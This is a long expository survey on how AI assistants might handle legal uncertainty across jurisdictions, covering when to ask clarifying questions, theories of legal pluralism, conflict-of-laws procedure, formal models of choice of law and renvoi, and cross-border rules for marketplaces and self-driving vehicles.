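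The general version also prevents pointless questions. An assistant might think the nurse is equally likely to be in either of two German states that have the same rule on religious leave. If it asked which one, the nurse's reply wouldn't change its answer.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these values in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of the tasks involved jurisdiction. The method also depends on the model's probabilities, so a model that reported 95% confidence when its true accuracy was 75% would estimate the expected loss from an error at 1 and stay silent.

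The method also measures success by what the user wants. But before the hospital's assistant sends records abroad, *L* should include the harm to the patient, even if the nurse would rather not answer a question.

Current models often ask for clarification less than such a rule would recommend. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still almost never ask about it. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini sought very few clarifications with its reasoning effort set above low.

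### Asking, stating an assumption or covering several jurisdictions

An assistant that is unsure of the jurisdiction can ask, or it can answer without mentioning its assumption. It can also state the assumption at the start, as in "This assumes that you work in Germany", or answer for several places. The table extends the illustration with more invented numbers. Correcting a stated assumption counts as a burden of 3 on the user. An answer for two countries adds a reading burden of 1.5 and leaves a 5% chance that the user is in neither.

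| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer for Germany without saying so | 0.25 × 20 = 5 |
| Ask | 2 |
| State the assumption, if 80% of users would notice a wrong one | 0.25 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20) = 1.6 |
| State the assumption, if 50% would notice | 0.25 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 20) ≈ 2.9 |
| Answer for two countries | 1.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.5 |

On these numbers, if at least 71% of users would notice a mistake, stating the assumption is better than asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar effect with simulated users. When users could easily correct an answer, the system asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total.

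Real users may be less alert. In a pilot by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Is That Clear?*), 21 people reviewed AI recommendations, and only six noticed a recommendation that broke a requirement they had in front of them. An assumption stated in the first line should be easier to catch, provided it concerns something the user knows. The nurse knows which country she works in but may not know which collective agreement covers her.

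Stating an assumption is also little use if the assistant acts before the user can object. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. The Spec says that the assistant should generally attempt the task, and that a stated assumption may be better than a trivial question. It also warns that a wrong assumption can lead to actions that are hard to reverse, such as a financial transaction. By that standard, the assistant could state an assumption when it explains the nurse's leave, but should ask before it sends a patient's records abroad.

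Answering for several jurisdictions makes sense when there are few candidates and the rules are short. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats extra answers as worthwhile if they improve accuracy enough to justify the added words. How much they must improve it depends on the setting, since a list is tiresome to hear from a voice assistant. The choice of places matters too. If the list always included the US, as many answers in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test did, the nurse would have to read an extra answer she couldn't use.

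An AI system can offer general help and ask for the user's location in the same response. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. The recommended answer offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks for the tenant's location and the date of notice before giving a filing deadline. Stating the same deadline everywhere would be wrong in many places, and refusing to discuss housing law would be unhelpful.

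Asking can also make users check the answer less carefully. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat. The half who first answered two questions about their preferences were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The nurse might likewise check an answer about German leave less carefully because the assistant had asked where she worked. The assistant should still begin its answer by naming the country and the hospital policy it has applied, so that she can see whether it used her reply correctly.

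## Legal pluralism: how overlapping legal orders coexist

Even after the assistant knows where the nurse works and who employs her, it has several sets of rules to consider, only some of which the state issued. Anthropologists and lawyers have studied such overlaps since the early twentieth century. They disagree about which rules are law and what to do when they conflict. An assistant that keeps a list of the norms that bear on a person has to take a position on both questions.

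### Custom under colonial rule

*Legal Pluralism* (Merry, 1988) traces the idea to anthropologists who worked in colonised villages in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. They wanted to know how people kept order without European law, and gradually realised that the villagers lived under both their own law and the coloniser's. In Africa, the British and French let customary law stand unless they found it "repugnant to natural justice, equity, and good conscience" or inconsistent with written law.

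Colonial powers also influenced what counted as custom. Merry cites Francis Snyder's research on rice farmers in Senegal. Senegalese people who knew European languages explained local law to the Europeans, who accepted the versions that best fitted their own ideas about land ownership. Snyder concluded that the resulting "customary law" was a new product of the colonial state.

Many states still recognise customary law. Tamanaha (2021), in *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations*, quotes a World Bank report's estimate that about 85% of Sierra Leone's population falls under customary law.

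John Griffiths called this kind of arrangement "weak" legal pluralism in *What Is Legal Pluralism?* (Journal of Legal Pluralism and Unofficial Law, 1986). In weak pluralism, the state applies different bodies of law to different groups, and each body depends on the state's recognition. In "strong" pluralism, a social group has several legal orders that do not belong to a single system, whether or not the state recognises them. Griffiths thought that only strong pluralism really departs from "legal centralism", the belief that all law comes from the state. *Legal Pluralism and Analytical Jurisprudence* objects that pluralists wrongly attribute this belief to mainstream legal theorists.

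The nurse's hospital has both kinds of pluralism. The church's employment rules have legal effect under the German constitution, while the ward's custom about swaps does not depend on the state.

Merry explains that under weak pluralism, officials have to decide which group a person belongs to, whether she can change groups, and whose law governs dealings between members of different groups. Educated Africans in the colonial period, for example, resented being judged under African law instead of European law.

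The line between weak and strong pluralism is also not always clear. Shahar's *State, Society and the Relations Between Them* objects that Griffiths's distinction treats the state as a single body clearly separate from society. If a German labour judge took the ward's custom into account when deciding a dispute, the case would be hard to classify as either weak or strong pluralism.

### Moore's semi-autonomous social field

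*Law and Social Change* (Moore, 1973) defines a semi-autonomous social field as a setting that can generate rules and get people to comply with them, but is also open to rules and pressures from outside. The setting can be an organisation, a trade or a neighbourhood. The concept helps explain how unofficial rules and state law affect each other.

Moore's first example is the trade in expensive dresses in New York. Contractors sewed dresses for firms that designed and sold them. A union contract limited working hours, but each design sold for only a short time, so in busy periods everyone worked longer than the contract allowed. The union's agent overlooked this, and the contractor gave him whiskey at Christmas and dresses for his wife. Nobody could sue for these gifts, but a contractor who neglected these relationships would go out of business. The agent's tolerance was valuable only because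 he could have enforced the contract. The legal rule therefore affected people's behaviour even though they regularly broke it. Moore did no fieldwork in the trade and relied on an informant and some reading, so the example illustrates her concept but is weak evidence about the industry.

Sally Falk Moore did fieldwork among the Chagga of Mount Kilimanjaro in 1968 and 1969. In 1963 the government of newly independent Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, had converted all private freehold land into government leases. Most Chagga families kept the same plots with the same practical rights, and people went on buying and selling land. Someone who could no longer legally sell an unused plot could put up a small building and sell that. But the law helped families who farmed land their ancestors had borrowed. They could now tell the lending family to pay for the coffee trees and buildings or give up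 its claim.

Relatives and neighbours had more control over land than the new law did. A son couldn't sue his father for a plot, and he risked his future by displeasing him. A man who lost his neighbours' support might find that his witnesses didn't come to court. An assistant that knew only the 1963 law would have been wrong about who controlled the land, while one that knew only local custom would have missed the borrowers' stronger position.

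Moore argues that legal and non-legal rules can be equally effective but differ in who would ultimately apply the sanction. She accepts that studying all binding rules together can be useful, but anyone interested in how legislation changes behaviour may need to distinguish where each rule comes from and who enforces it.

### Pluralism in industrial societies

From the late 1970s, scholars applied these ideas widely to countries such as the United States and Britain. Merry calls their work "the new legal pluralism". They studied the written codes, tribunals and security forces of factories, corporations and universities, and the informal rules of families and work groups. In this view, almost every society is legally plural.

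Merry welcomes the wider scope but doubts that all these rules should be called law, because the term could then cover most of social life. She also considers state law fundamentally different from other orders, since it has the state's coercive power behind it and influences how the others work. For instance, Papua New Guinea created village courts in 1973 as informal alternatives to state courts. A later study found that they had copied the state courts' furniture and national flag, and their magistrates were asking for uniforms and handcuffs.

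People subject to several legal orders may choose the one that suits them. Merry describes Keebet von Benda-Beckmann's research in Indonesia, where people with a dispute shopped around for a forum and the forums competed for disputes. But not everyone had this choice. State courts refused to hear women's claims to rice plots because only the official representative of a lineage could sue. Their refusal reinforced the lineage head's control over the women's land.

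### Berman's case for managing conflict

*Global Legal Pluralism* (Berman, 2007) extends the idea to conflicts across borders. In 2000 a French court asserted jurisdiction over Yahoo, a US internet company, because people in France could get Nazi memorabilia through its auction sites, in breach of French law. Yahoo objected that France was imposing its law on the United States, where the constitution protected the material. Berman points out that France could make the same complaint, because if it can't keep the material out, US free-speech law in effect governs what people in France can see. The transaction takes place both inside and outside France, so its location doesn't settle which country's law should apply.

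Berman opposes two common responses to such conflicts. One is to assign each dispute to the state with the best territorial claim, and the other is to harmonise the rules so that everyone follows the same ones. Both are meant to eliminate overlap, which he considers impossible when trade, communication and people's loyalties cross borders. He also thinks conflict can be useful, because it exposes communities to alternative ideas and gives them an occasion to debate those ideas.

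One of his examples concerns the right of foreign defendants to contact their consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by Mexico that US states had denied this right to Mexican nationals. The ruling was technically unenforceable in the United States, but an Oklahoma court that was not subordinate to the international court still took its view seriously, halting an execution and ordering a hearing.

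Berman wants decision-makers to recognise that several communities may have a legitimate claim over the same act, look for ways to reconcile their norms, and defer to another community where possible. He would not defer to norms that are repressive, violent or profoundly illiberal, but he argues that a decision-maker who refuses on those grounds should at least have to explain why. His article surveys nine kinds of mechanism for handling competing claims, and later cases show how three of them work.

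A margin of appreciation is the leeway an international court gives states in applying a shared standard. In *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011), a mother objected to crucifixes in the classrooms of her sons' state school. The European Court of Human Rights noted that European countries had no consensus on religious symbols in state schools, and held that the decision whether to display crucifixes fell within Italy's margin. An assistant can't infer from the judgment that schools elsewhere in Europe are allowed to display them, because another country could use its margin to ban them.

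Under a limited autonomy regime, a state lets a group govern certain matters by its own law. Greece has long had such a regime for the Muslim minority in Western Thrace. In *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018), a Muslim man had left his whole estate to his wife in a will made under Greek civil law. Greek courts applied Islamic inheritance law instead, and she lost three-quarters of the estate. The European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had discriminated against her because of her husband's religion. Earlier that year, Greece had made the use of Islamic law in such cases optional. A record of a group's law therefore needs to show whether the law applies to every member or only to those who choose it.

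Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong to the lower level of government unless that level can't handle them adequately. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a regulation on the right to strike in cross-border disputes. For the first time, enough national parliaments objected on subsidiarity grounds to force a formal review. The Commission denied that it had breached the principle but withdrew the proposal for lack of political support. An AI assistant that had treated the proposal as the future rule for all member states would have been wrong.

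In each of these cases, an institution with recognised authority decided how much leeway to give another legal order. An AI assistant has no such authority. It can tell a user that a court has granted a state or a religious group some leeway, but it shouldn't grant leeway on its own initiative.

### Michaels on the neglect of conflict of laws

Michaels (2020), in *Global Legal Pluralism and Conflict of Laws*, agrees that legal orders are plural and that not all of them belong to states. But he argues that pluralists say little about how these orders should interact because most of them ignore conflict of laws, a discipline with centuries of experience in cases linked to several legal orders. This criticism is less fair to Berman, who includes conflict of laws among the nine mechanisms he surveys. Michaels acknowledges that Berman proposes a version of it, but notes that Berman offers no concrete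 rules.

Michaels also finds the alternatives inadequate. The principle that a later law overrides an earlier one assumes that the same lawmaker made both. A higher law can settle a conflict only if both sides accept that it is higher. Judges from different systems may try to resolve a conflict through dialogue, but they can fail to agree, or the more powerful side can impose its view. He considers most of Berman's mechanisms simple forms of restraint, in which one legal order limits its own reach to make room for another. If every order does this, some conduct may be left with no rule to govern it.

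Under conflict-of-laws rules, a court can keep a case and apply foreign law to part of it. Michaels gives the example of a German court deciding whether a husband who lives with his wife in Italy owes her compensation for harm he caused her in France. The court might apply French law to one issue, Italian law to another, and German law to a third.

Michaels uses the case of Yassin Kadi to show what this approach could add. The UN Security Council had required states to freeze the assets of people allegedly linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, without giving them a way to contest their listing. The European Union implemented this through a regulation, which Kadi challenged. A lower EU court treated international law as superior and declined to test the regulation against European rights. The European Court of Justice later applied only EU law and ruled in Kadi's favour. Michaels suggests a court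 could instead have accepted the UN's decision about who was on the list, but applied EU law to how a listed person could challenge it.

The same division could help the nurse, although Michaels doesn't discuss AI systems. The nurse's religious community can say whether a day is holy and what believers should do on it. German law and her contract determine whether the hospital has to give her the day off and how she must apply for it. An assistant that separated these questions would have less need to decide whether her faith or her employer should prevail.

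Conflict of laws would need adapting before an assistant could use it this way. Michaels concedes that it currently deals mainly with private law and the laws of states. A non-state order may have no rule on the issue, and some communities have no clear answer until their members have discussed the question. Another difficulty, which Michaels doesn't raise, is that an assistant has no legal order of its own. A court always starts from its own legal order, which determines when it applies another's rules. Someone has to choose an assistant's starting point, and that choice affects the answer. For instance, an assistant that reasoned like a German labour court might leave out the swap custom, even though the nurse's colleagues would hold her to it.

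### Tamanaha on what counts as law

Tamanaha thinks many pluralists, including Berman, count far too much as law. Berman has found law in university tenure committees, in families and even in the way people wait in line. Tamanaha argues that counting these as law turns legal pluralism into a theory of social norms in general. Griffiths came to a similar conclusion in 2006, when he wrote that sociologists would do better to drop the word "law" from their theories and speak of "normative pluralism".

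In Tamanaha's alternative, law is whatever people in a given social setting collectively recognise as law. This includes French law, Jewish law and the customary law of Aboriginal Australians, but not the internal rules of Harvard University. When Twitter and Facebook banned Donald Trump in 2021, they were enforcing their terms of service, which Tamanaha classes as private regulation. He still considers private regulation important, and notes that private organisations enforce far more of the rules that affect people's lives than state legal systems do.

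Tamanaha also criticises Michaels's earlier argument that one legal order counts as law for another only if the other recognises it. On that view, Aboriginal property law was not law for the Australian state until an Australian court recognised it in *Mabo v. Queensland* (1992), although Aboriginal people had lived by it all along. The disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem, because Tamanaha accepts that each state decides what counts as law for its own purposes, and Michaels's work on conflict of laws is mainly about that decision.

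Two legal orders can also each refuse to recognise the other's marriages or divorces. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that an Islamic marriage that did not meet the state's requirements was a "non-marriage". The Islamic Council of Europe has issued a religious opinion that a civil divorce granted at the wife's request does not end an Islamic marriage. A woman can therefore be unmarried under English law while her religious community still considers her married.

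Tamanaha sorts law into three broad categories:

- Community law covers everyday dealings, such as property, injuries, marriage, inheritance and debts.
- Regime law supports the governing power, and includes taxes, military service and border controls.
- Cross-polity law deals with matters between or across political units, and includes international law, conflict of laws and religious rulings followed in several countries.

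He shows how they can combine in a dispute over a dead man's land. The man's brothers claim it under customary law and cite the UN declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples. His widow claims a share under state law and cites the UN convention on discrimination against women. An assistant that relied on international law to settle the dispute would find support for both sides.

The categories describe what a law does rather than who made it, and a modern state's legal system usually contains all three, so they can't replace a record of who issued each norm. They also leave out the hospital's roster policy and the ward's custom, which Tamanaha wouldn't call law. Collective recognition also doesn't settle whose view counts when members of a community disagree, including when some members reject its rules.

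### What belongs on a list of norms

The table applies these views to two possible entries on an assistant's list. None of the works is about AI, so the answers are inferences from what each scholar says about law.

| View | A forum's posting rule | A religious duty | What a place on the list means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pluralism | Only if state law gives it effect, for example as a contract | Only if state law recognises it | The state gives the norm its authority and can withdraw it |
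| Griffiths's strong pluralism | Yes | Yes | The norm operates in a group, with or without the state's approval |
| Moore | Yes, if the forum can get people to comply | Yes, on the same condition | People may face consequences for a breach |
| Merry | Yes, marked as non-state | Yes, marked as non-state | The norm may be effective but lacks the state's coercive power |
| Berman | Yes | Yes | A decision-maker should consider the norm, and defer to it or explain why not |
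| Michaels | If the deciding legal order recognises it for the issue at hand | On the same condition | The norm can govern that issue only |
| Tamanaha | Yes, as private regulation | Yes, as law if the community regards it as law | The norm has a status in its own community, which other orders may reject |

Most of these views support a broad list, and whether a rule is called "law" matters less to an assistant than who enforces it and where it applies. Franz von Benda-Beckmann's *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?* similarly criticizes the debate for focusing too much on the link between law and the state. A forum's ban on recommending drug doses belongs on the list for anyone who posts there, because moderators can remove the post. The ban has no authority over what the same person tells patients at work.

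The list should therefore record which other legal orders give effect to each norm, as well as the norm's issuer and sanction. Suppose a Muslim woman in England asks whether her civil divorce leaves her free to remarry. An assistant could use these fields to tell her that English law allows it, but that the Islamic Council of Europe would still consider her married until a recognised Muslim body dissolved the marriage. It could add that other Muslim authorities may disagree. Listing only state law would omit a rule that could matter greatly to her, and listing both rules simply as "applicable" would leave her unsure which had legal force.

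Listing a norm can give it authority in practice, even if it doesn't do so formally. Merry recounts that the anthropologist Leopold Pospisil returned to the Kapauku people of New Guinea and found Dutch administrators using his book to determine Kapauku customary law. Pospisil also said that one local faction had co-opted him during his research. If a hospital's managers settled shift-swap disputes by asking the assistant, its description of the ward's custom could likewise become the rule, even if that description came from only one group of nurses.

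## Choosing the applicable law: court procedure and formal models

An assistant can tell a woman in England that two legal orders disagree about her divorce, but a court has to give one judgment. When a case has links to several countries, conflict of laws tells the court which country's rules to use. The court works through four questions in order:

1. Jurisdiction: may this country's courts hear the case?
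2. Competence: which of the country's courts should hear it?
3. Choice of law: which country's rules decide the dispute?
4. Substance: what do those rules require on these facts?

If the country has no jurisdiction, or the claimant has gone to the wrong court, the judge rejects the case without considering who is right. The judge decides jurisdiction, competence and choice of law under the rules of the court's own country, including any treaties and EU regulations that bind it. The judge applies foreign law only if those rules select it.

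The country that hears a case can differ from the country whose law decides it. Suppose an Italian driver injures an English tourist in Spain. The tourist can sue in Italy, where the driver lives, or in Spain, where the accident happened. If the tourist sues in Italy, the Italian court will hear the case but apply Spanish law.

### Connecting factors and their exceptions

The place of the accident is the connecting factor in the tourist's case. Rotolo and Sartor (2024), in *Logical Models for Private International Law*, trace the usual approach to the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny. He wanted simple, neutral rules that would always select the country most closely connected to the dispute. Different kinds of dispute have different connecting factors, such as nationality for personal status and location for land.

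The parties to a contract can usually choose which law governs it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, lets them choose a law for all or part of the contract and change their choice later. If an employment contract names no law, Rome I by default applies the law of the country where the employee habitually works. A nurse who lives in Austria and works in Germany would then normally come under German employment law.

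A connecting factor can still leave room for argument. When a contract named no law, the Rome Convention, the treaty that Rome I replaced, applied the law of the country most closely connected with the contract. It presumed that this was the home country of the party supplying the main thing contracted for, such as goods or software. Courts disagreed about how strong the presumption was. In 1992 a Dutch court followed it and applied Dutch law to a Dutch company's sale of a paper press, although almost everything else about the sale pointed to France. An English court set the presumption aside and applied German law to a German promoter's contract with the English band Oasis. In 2009 the European Court of Justice allowed courts to disregard the presumption whenever another country had a closer connection.

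The parties' freedom to choose the law also has limits. The European Parliament and Council define overriding mandatory provisions as rules that a country considers crucial to protecting its public interests, such as its political, social or economic organisation. A court applies its own country's overriding mandatory provisions whatever law the contract names. It may also give effect to those of the country where the parties must perform the contract, if those provisions make performance unlawful. Consumers have separate protection. An Italian who buys web hosting from a US company, under terms that choose New York courts and US law, can generally still sue in Italy and rely on Italian consumer law. An AI company's terms of service therefore don't settle which law protects its users.

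Under the public-policy exception, a court first works out what the selected foreign law would require, then refuses to apply it if the result offends the fundamental values of the court's own legal order. For example, a country that allows only monogamous marriage may refuse to recognise a foreign polygamous marriage. Rotolo and Sartor add that the court must then find another rule to decide the case.

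### Interest analysis in the United States

Many US states use a different method, interest analysis. The court asks what each state's rule is for, and whether applying it to this case would serve that purpose.

Suppose two residents of state A drive into state B and crash, and the passenger sues the driver. State B bars passengers from suing their drivers, to protect its insurers from fraudulent claims. State A allows such claims so that injured people receive compensation. Under a fixed rule that applies the law of the place of harm, state B's law governs and the passenger gets nothing. Under interest analysis, state B has no interest in applying its rule because no insurer from state B is involved, so state A's law applies and the passenger can recover.

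If the driver and her insurer came from state B, both states would have an interest in applying their own law. Under interest analysis this would be a genuine conflict, and the court would need a further principle to resolve it.

Fixed rules can reach some of the same results by including exceptions. Italy's 1995 private international law statute generally applies the law of the place of harm to injury cases, but if everyone involved is a citizen and resident of the same country, that country's law applies instead. A program can follow this rule once it has the facts. For interest analysis, it would also have to establish the purpose of each law, and judges often disagree about that. Fixed rules are therefore easier to formalise, but they do not always select a suitable law. Rotolo and Sartor mention that courts may need to depart from them in the areas of human rights, environmental damage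 and harm that occurs in several countries at once.

### Yahoo and LICRA

The French case about Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's auction site shows that even a fixed connecting factor can decide a dispute by itself. LICRA, a French anti-racism league, sued Yahoo in Paris in April 2000, and a union of Jewish students joined the case. Yahoo argued that its services were meant mainly for people in the United States, that its servers were there, and that the US constitution protected the listings. These arguments all relied on where Yahoo acted.

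The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) relied on the place of harm instead. Displaying the objects in France broke French criminal law and harmed the two associations there. The court added that Yahoo knew it was addressing people in France, because it showed them advertisements in French. Relying on the place of the act would have led to US law, which allowed the auctions, while the place of harm led to French law, which prohibited them. Savigny's neutral rules don't help much here, because the choice between the two factors determines which side wins.

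Yahoo also said it couldn't keep French users out. Court-appointed experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses. Two of the three experts thought it could reach almost 90% if it asked the remaining users to declare their nationality. The County Court of Paris considered this effective enough and gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

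Yahoo then asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States, and won on free-speech grounds. The Ninth Circuit overturned that judgment in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme* (2006) without deciding the free-speech question. Six of the eleven judges voted to dismiss Yahoo's case, three because they thought the California court had no jurisdiction over the French associations and three because they thought the dispute was not yet ready for a decision. By then Yahoo had banned most such listings, for reasons it said were unrelated to the French orders.

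An AI agent that writes auction listings for a US company would face the same problem. It could know where the company, its servers and the readers are and still not know which of those locations should count in choosing the applicable law.

### Dung and Sartor's modular model

Phan Minh Dung and Giovanni Sartor turned the court's procedure into a formal model in 2011. As Rotolo and Sartor describe it, each legal system *L* has three sets of rules in addition to its ordinary law:

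- ChJur(*L*) determines whether the courts of *L* have jurisdiction.
- ChComp(*L*) determines which of those courts is competent.
- ChLaw(*L*) determines which legal system's rules the court should apply.

The model keeps each set in a separate module, and has further modules for each country's ordinary law, for treaties and for the facts of the case. One module can query another. The expression call(*M* + Case, *q*) asks whether module *M*, combined with the facts, supports the conclusion *q*. In simplified notation, an Italian court's decision follows from four such calls:

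decision(Case, Court, Outcome) ←
call(ChJur(Italy) + Case, Italy has jurisdiction),
call(ChComp(Italy) + Case, Court is competent),
call(ChLaw(Italy) + Case, the law of *X* applies),
call(Law(*X*) + Case, Outcome).

The third call fills in the country *X*, and the fourth queries that country's law for the outcome. Italian contract law and the law of *X* need not be consistent, because the program applies only one of them to the substance of the dispute. By contrast, most formal approaches to conflicting norms put all the norms in one knowledge base and then rank or revise them.

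In one of Dung and Sartor's examples, an Italian spaghetti maker contracts to deliver goods to a British company, and the contract says that US law applies. The Italian company fails to deliver on time because extreme weather has prevented its supplier from sending flour, and the British company sues. The table shows how the modules apply to this case.

| Query | Module that answers | Deciding fact | Answer |
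|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Italy's jurisdiction rules | The Italian company has its home in Italy | Italian courts may hear the case |
| Competence | Italy's competence rules | That home is in this court's district | This court may hear the case |
| Choice of law | Italy's choice-of-law rules, which query the Rome Convention | The contract names US law | US law applies |
| Substance | US contract law | The company didn't deliver on time | The company must pay damages |

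Under Italian law, the spaghetti maker would have owed nothing, since the failure had an external cause and the company was not at fault. If the contract had named no law, the law of the supplier's home country, Italy, would have applied under the Rome Convention's presumption, and the company would have won. The example simplifies by treating US law as a single system; contract law in the United States is mostly state law, so a real contract would name the law of a state such as New York.

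Dung and Sartor themselves apply the modules to a different case, in which a British software supplier sues an Italian buyer in Italy under a contract that does not say which country's law governs it. Under the Rome Convention's presumption, the law of the supplier's home country governs, so the Italian court applies UK law. The buyer has to pay the full 20,000 euros of compensation fixed in the contract, which the court could have reduced under Italian law.

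The modules use default reasoning. For instance, the program assumes the parties have chosen no law until it finds a clause that shows otherwise. Rival interpretations can also have their own modules, such as one for the strict Dutch reading of the Rome Convention's presumption and one for the looser English reading. If the two readings lead to different outcomes, the program reports both as possible. An assistant could do the same and tell a user that her case depends on a question the courts have not settled.

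Dung and Sartor modelled only contract cases and took the facts as given. They left out overriding mandatory provisions, the public-policy exception and the EU law that courts in member states apply alongside national law. They also left out cases where a court steps aside because another court is better placed or has already started proceedings, and cases where the selected country's rules refer to yet another country.

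The model doesn't always identify a single court, as later software built on it shows. Calegari, Contissa and colleagues (2020), in *Arg-tuProlog*, give the example of Marius, who lives in Rome and has a business in Sofia. If somebody wants to sue him, the program reports that both Italian and Bulgarian courts have jurisdiction, and the claimant chooses where to bring the case.

Rotolo and Sartor also question whether selecting one legal system fully removes the conflict. If the Italian party were a public body and the Italian constitution protected its official from liability for a failure in good faith, an Italian judge could hardly apply US contract law and ignore the constitution.

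A court that applies a foreign rule must also interpret it. In one of Rotolo and Sartor's examples, a Cameroonian mother asks an Italian court to declare an Italian man the father of her child. Italian choice-of-law rules select Cameroonian law, which sets a deadline of two years after the man stopped living with the mother or supporting the child. The Cameroonian code's word for support, *entretien*, could include occasional payments or only regular ones, and this could determine whether she has sued in time. In their formalisation, occasional support counts under a literal reading in Cameroon, while an Italian judge influenced by the Italian constitution might require regular support. An AI assistant could also find the right statute but misinterpret it by reading it as lawyers in another country would.

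### When one country's rules refer back to another's

Dung and Sartor set aside cases in which choice-of-law rules refer a court from one country's law to another's and back. Markovich (2019), in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*, describes a real case of this kind. Sándor Farkas moved to France, leaving behind a house in Hungary. He found a partner in France and gave up his Hungarian citizenship for French. After his death, his siblings asked a Hungarian notary to settle the estate, hoping to get the house.

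Hungarian choice-of-law rules assigned inheritance to the law of the dead man's nationality, which was French. French rules assigned the inheritance of land and buildings to the law of the country where they were located, which was Hungary. If the notary had followed each country's rules in turn, she would have gone back and forth between French and Hungarian law forever.

Hungarian law at the time had a rule to prevent this. A notary sent to foreign law had to apply that country's inheritance rules directly and ignore its choice-of-law rules, unless those rules referred the case back to Hungary. Lawyers call such a referral *renvoi*. In that case Hungarian law applied, so the notary used it to decide who inherited the house. For deaths since August 2015, EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the person last lived, so a case like this one would now normally come under French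 law.

Van Berkel, Markovich and colleagues (2023), in *Arguing About Choosing a Normative System*, represent the notary's reasoning as a chain of countries, ⟨Hungary, France, Hungary⟩. Four conditions control how a chain grows:

- For any set of facts, each country's rules name exactly one country.
- The chain ends as soon as a country appears for the second time.
- A country may limit the number of referrals its authorities follow. Hungary's limit was one.
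- A country may allow one referral beyond its limit if that referral leads back to itself.

The loop check ensures that a chain of referrals ends even if no country sets a limit. With *n* countries, a chain can reach at most *n* − 1 countries beyond the first, so the *n*th referral, at the latest, must return to a country already in the chain, and the chain stops there. A limit of *k* referrals ends the chain after at most *k* steps, or *k* + 1 if the last one leads back to the start.

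The model treats each possible result as an argument that other arguments can defeat. After one referral, Hungary's limit gives the notary a licence to apply French law. The referral back creates an argument against that licence, along with a new licence to apply Hungarian law. Under the example's simplified rules, French law would give the house to the partner, while Hungarian law gives it to the siblings. The argument for the siblings survives because the licence to apply Hungarian law survives.

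Even with the loop stopped, the authorities in two countries can follow their own rules correctly and reach opposite results. Suppose the partner had started proceedings in France, and French rules had the same limit and exception as Hungary's. The chain would have been ⟨France, Hungary, France⟩, and she would have inherited the house under French law, the opposite of the result in Hungary.

This gives people a reason to choose where they sue, a practice called forum shopping. Van Berkel and colleagues illustrate it with three countries whose rules refer a case from country 1 to country 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 1. Each country has a limit of two referrals. In their text, all three countries have the exception for referral back, but their stated results hold only if country 2 alone has it. The table shows both versions.

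| Case starts in | Only country 2 has the exception | All three have the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 1 → 2 → 3: law of country 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 → 1: law of country 1 |
| Country 2 | 2 → 3 → 1 → 2: law of country 2 | 2 → 3 → 1 → 2: law of country 2 |
| Country 3 | 3 → 1 → 2: law of country 2 | 3 → 1 → 2 → 3: law of country 3 |

In the model, choosing one starting country rules out the arguments that depend on starting elsewhere, so a lawyer can compare the outcomes of starting in each country. If only country 2's law imposes a certain duty, a party who wants to enforce it should start in country 2 or 3 in the first version, and only in country 2 in the second. A duty that all three countries impose applies wherever the case starts, so a party can't avoid it by forum shopping.

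Van Berkel and colleagues leave public-policy exceptions for later work. They also assume that each country's rules name exactly one other country, which hides the step of deciding what kind of case it is. Lawyers often dispute this step. One country might treat a widow's claim to a house as inheritance and another as marital property, and the two categories can have different connecting factors. Markovich leaves this question for further research.

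### Electronic marketplaces and vehicles

Dung and Sartor suggest using the same approach for software agents that trade on different electronic marketplaces. If an agent from one marketplace buys from an agent on another, the marketplaces need rules about which of them hears a dispute and whose code it applies. They don't need a shared code or an agreement about whose code ranks higher. Markovich proposes a wider use, in AI systems that affect people with different moral rules, because conflict of laws treats legal systems as equals.

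The marketplace proposal is plausible because a marketplace has identifiable members and written rules, and can appoint someone to settle disputes. Private dispute bodies already work this way. For example, arbitrators in internet domain name disputes usually apply the policies of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those names, rather than the law of a state.

Self-driving vehicles are an easier case in another respect, since traffic law generally depends on where the vehicle is. A vehicle that crosses a border must switch to another set of rules immediately. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, gives the example of turning right at a red light, which most US states allow and some countries forbid. It recommends standard machine-readable traffic rules, similar to standard digital maps. *Towards Lawful Autonomous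 Driving* (2026), which uses a language model to derive driving requirements from traffic laws, points out that speed limits also differ between cities.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, address an earlier stage, when designers adapt a UK-compliant vehicle for the US market. Their system gives each rule one number for its country and another for its force: 4 for requirements and prohibitions, 3 for what is desirable, 2 for recommendations and 1 for permissions. When two rules conflict, the one with greater force takes precedence. If their force is equal, the designer can prefer the target country's rule.

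| Subject | UK rule | US rule | Result for the US market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Drive on the left (4) | Drive on the right (4) | Drive on the right, because the US is the target |
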